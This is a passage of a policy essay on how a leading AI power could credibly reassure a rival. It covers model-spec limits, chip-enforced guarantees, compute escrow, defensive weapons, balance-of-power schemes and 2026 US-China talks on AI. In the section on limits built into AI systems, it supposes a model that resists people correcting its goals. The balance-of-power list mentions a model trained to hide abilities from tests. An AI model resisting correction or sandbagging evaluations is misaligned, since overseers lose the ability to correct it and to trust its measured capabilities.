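If the rival is certain of the first two beliefs, the leader has to persuade it that the chance of abuse is no more than 10%. If the rival puts both at 50%, it holds back even when it thinks the chance of abuse is 40%. Patell and Guest therefore find restraint hard to establish with a rival that is sure of losing and much more practical with one that has realistic doubts.

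The game also assumes that an attack always works. If an attack has only a 50% chance of stopping the leader, the threshold doubles to 20%, and at 25% it rises to 40%. Hardened data centres therefore complement restraint, because a leader that is harder to stop doesn't have to be as convincing about how it will use its advantage.

The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If the rival thinks exploitation would be 100 times as bad as a war, it would prefer war to any risk of exploitation above 1%, so a 7.5% risk is far too high. A leader could respond by ruling out the worst outcomes first. A believable promise never to overthrow the rival's government would reduce the loss the rival expects from exploitation, even if it still expected the leader to bully it over trade.

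Domestic rules might reduce the chance that one person's change of mind leads to exploitation. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty and giving Congress more control over the use of force. The wording of such laws would matter. A 2014 war powers bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week, but an AI-run attack might involve no soldiers and end within an hour. The president can also delay telling most members of Congress about covert action. Another risk is that rivals might infer from new rules for AI-based weapons that such weapons are close.

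### Limits built into AI systems

A model specification sets out how a developer wants its AI to behave. American developers could add to theirs a rule against helping to violate another country's sovereignty, which the United States has already pledged to respect in the United Nations Charter. A weak version of the rule would only be a signal. Under the strong version, every American AI system would refuse to help attack a rival's sovereignty, even if the US government ordered it to.

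To rely on the strong version, a rival would have to verify that every powerful model it knows about has the limit, that nobody has removed it, and that there are no secret models. Ruling out secret models might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the United States.

Limits on what AI systems will do are also unreliable. Developers cannot yet make these systems consistently refuse certain requests, and anyone who has a model's parameters can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. A model that refuses to plan an attack might still help invent a material or an engine that is later used in a weapon.

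AI systems also help build their successors, so the limit would have to pass from each generation to the next. Patell and Guest consider a model that refuses to help build any successor without the same limit. Such a model might also resist people who wanted to correct a mistake in its goals, and a government could use the same method to make bad principles permanent.

### Limits built into chips

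In *Part III* of a report on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose using hardware to enforce limits on AI. Each AI chip would come with a second processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant case, that could confirm what the chip had done or block it from doing certain things. A rival could then check a claim about a training run without seeing the model.

Verifying a leader's compliance would not by itself guarantee restraint, because a leader that was about to win could stop cooperating. Chips that blocked forbidden programs would be a stronger safeguard, because the block would still work if the owner moved the chips to a secret site.

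Both sides would have to trust a device that one of them could have designed with a hidden flaw. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two processors, one made by each bloc, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. They also want inspectors to oversee the factories and test about one finished device in 1,000 in great detail. If the test always recognises a compromised device, this sampling has a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10% chance for a batch of 100. Random testing is therefore much better at exposing a secret training project, which needs many chips, than at preventing the theft of a model, which might take only one compromised device.

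Chips made before the system existed, or in a hidden factory, would have no such limits. The technology might also take several years to develop, according to a related report that Patell and Guest cite. A leader with far better AI than anyone else might eventually break the seals or build new chips without them. Even so, seals that took a year to break could give a rival time to respond.

### Deposits

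In an escrow, an independent party holds assets until the others have kept their promises. The United States could put money or other property in escrow, which it would forfeit if it exploited a rival. Unlike a damaged reputation, this penalty can be as large as the parties want, and it doesn't depend on American voters caring about the promise.

The deposit might still become a weaker deterrent as AI makes the leader richer. If a country deposits assets worth 5% of its economy and AI then makes that economy ten times larger, the deposit is worth only half a percent of it. There is also no good date for returning the assets, since a patient aggressor could wait until it had them back and then attack.

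A deposit of computing power avoids some of these problems. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Patell and Guest point out that the United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to act against the host and the rival at the same time.

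A rival would need to verify that the chips abroad were a large share of the leader's total, and that the leader was not building replacements at home. It would also have to believe that the host country would act against the most powerful country in the world. The United States might be comfortable keeping its chips in a small, rich country that depended on American protection, but that country's threat to destroy them would do little to reassure China.

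### Weapons that can only defend

Eric Drexler proposed "active shields" in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). These are weapons with built-in controls that stop their owner from using them to attack. For example, a missile could stay locked until its sensors confirmed that an enemy had struck first.

A rival would have to check that the controls worked, that nobody could remove them, and that such weapons made up most of the leader's arsenal. The sensors would also have to resist deception by both sides. The leader might fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons, while the rival might hide a real attack to keep them locked. When they negotiated the conditions for unlocking, each side would have a reason to favour conditions that it secretly knew how to fake.

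A geographical limit is easier to check, because the weapon only has to detect its own location. Patell and Guest give the example of an intercontinental missile that disables itself when it enters the rival's airspace. Such a missile could not retaliate against the rival either, so its owner would give up part of its deterrent.

Defensive weapons are not always reassuring. A shield that stopped all retaliation, like Wohlstetter's leakproof air defence, would let the leader use its other weapons without fear of retaliation. A rival that depended on its nuclear forces might therefore fear the shield more than another hundred missiles.

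Another proposal is to have the leader's own equipment shut down if the leader strikes first. For instance, a detected attack might cut the power to its military data centres. Patell and Guest compare this to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. However, a false alarm could disarm an innocent country, and an enemy would have a strong reason to cause one.

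### Keeping rivals level

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of promise. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader pull ahead but rules out threats to other states' security, for example by banning technology that would undermine their nuclear weapons. A balance-of-power guarantee prevents anyone from getting too far ahead. In the example, if a decisive advantage is certainly possible and the chance of abuse stays at 30%, a balance-of-power guarantee that cuts the leader's chance of gaining the advantage from 100% to 30% lowers the risk to 9%, just below the threshold.

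There are several ways to keep the balance, and each requires different evidence:

- **Limit the resources that go into AI.** Special chips could confirm the size of a training run, and tracking the supply of chips could limit a country's total computing power. Better methods would still let developers do more with the same resources.
- **Limit what AI systems can do.** This is closer to what rivals fear, but it needs tests that a developer cannot cheat, perhaps by training its model to hide some abilities.
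- **Let each side switch off much of the other's computing power.** This would give a state that had fallen behind some bargaining power. It would be stable only if a country could still respond after losing its own chips. Otherwise, each would have a reason to switch the other off first.
- **Move all frontier development into one international project.** Members would have to confirm that nobody was running a secret project outside it, and governments would have to give up their national lead.
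- **Freeze the size of armed forces.** Inspectors could count drones and missiles without looking inside any AI system. However, a country might convert civilian drones quickly, or gain an advantage through cyberattacks and better planning without building anything.

A leader would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee, because it could then keep most of the benefits of its lead. But nobody can list every future technology that might threaten a nuclear deterrent, so verifying the guarantee could eventually mean monitoring all of a country's research. By the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, the other states might be too weak to object. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect states that have fallen behind to press for a balance of power early, while they still have some military and economic leverage. But the leader's advantage is also least certain then, and its government may see the least need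 to give anything up.

### Sharing the benefits

The model can also be extended to include Mueller's idea of inducements. Suppose c is 10, V is 100 and the risk of exploitation is 30%, so the rival attacks if it is offered nothing. It will hold back if peace brings it benefits worth 20 before the leader gains its advantage, as long as an attack would end them. Benefits promised for afterwards would have to be worth more, about 29, because the rival expects to receive them only 70% of the time.

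Access to the leader's models is one benefit that rivals could receive early. Aarne and Petrie describe a system in which a rival could run the leader's model privately on its own chips. The rival could not copy the model or remove its safeguards, and the leader could not take the model back. The chips could even prevent the leader from using a new model until it has shared it, though this would probably require a trusted third party to hold the model. More simply, the leader could agree to sell access at a reasonable market price.

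Sharing models in this way would also reassure the rival by narrowing the gap between the two sides. But the rival would need to check that it was getting the leader's best model, not an older one. It might also worry that the leader had hidden something in the model that the rival's inspections could miss. The leader would be giving a possible enemy a powerful research tool, and safeguards against misuse may fail.

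Other benefits need no special technology. Patell and Guest suggest that American diplomats emphasise uses of AI that would help everyone, such as eradicating diseases. A cure that China could make for itself would still be worth something to it if relations later broke down. But it would do little to calm a government that feared being overthrown, since a healthier population would not prevent that.

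### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss some of the dangers of AI. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed on 20 September 2026 that the two countries set up a system to alert each other to AI incidents, in talks that did not cover chip export controls. Later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to create the system and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November.

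InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. He thought a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. A quick explanation could stop a government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack.

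This might prevent a war that neither side wanted, but it does not address the fear that one side will win the race and abuse its power. The two presidents' next step does not address that fear either. After they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This understanding was broader than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that it did not appear in any written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. Even if both sides complied perfectly, people could still order an AI-assisted first strike.

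Meanwhile, the United States was trying to protect its lead. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said the military understanding would not affect the competition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A country can practise restraint while trying to win, but it then has to do more to reassure its rival. If the new rules persuaded China that the chance of an American win had risen from 50% to 70%, the risk of exploitation in the first row of the table above would rise from 7.5% to 10.5%, which is enough for an attack.

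China threatened countermeasures over the chip rules but kept talking. The two sides promised an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and closer cooperation on AI, according to China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Promises like these are easy to make, so Patell and Guest would not expect them to prove much. They see some value in regular meetings, where the leader can learn whether its rival believes its assurances or is considering an attack. Officials who already know each other may also find it easier to negotiate commitments with real penalties. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, was less hopeful and thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship could support.

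In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had safety in mind, but this technical exchange may also be the most useful item for restraint, because a limit on what an AI system can do is only as believable as the test for it. The two countries do not yet have a test they both trust.
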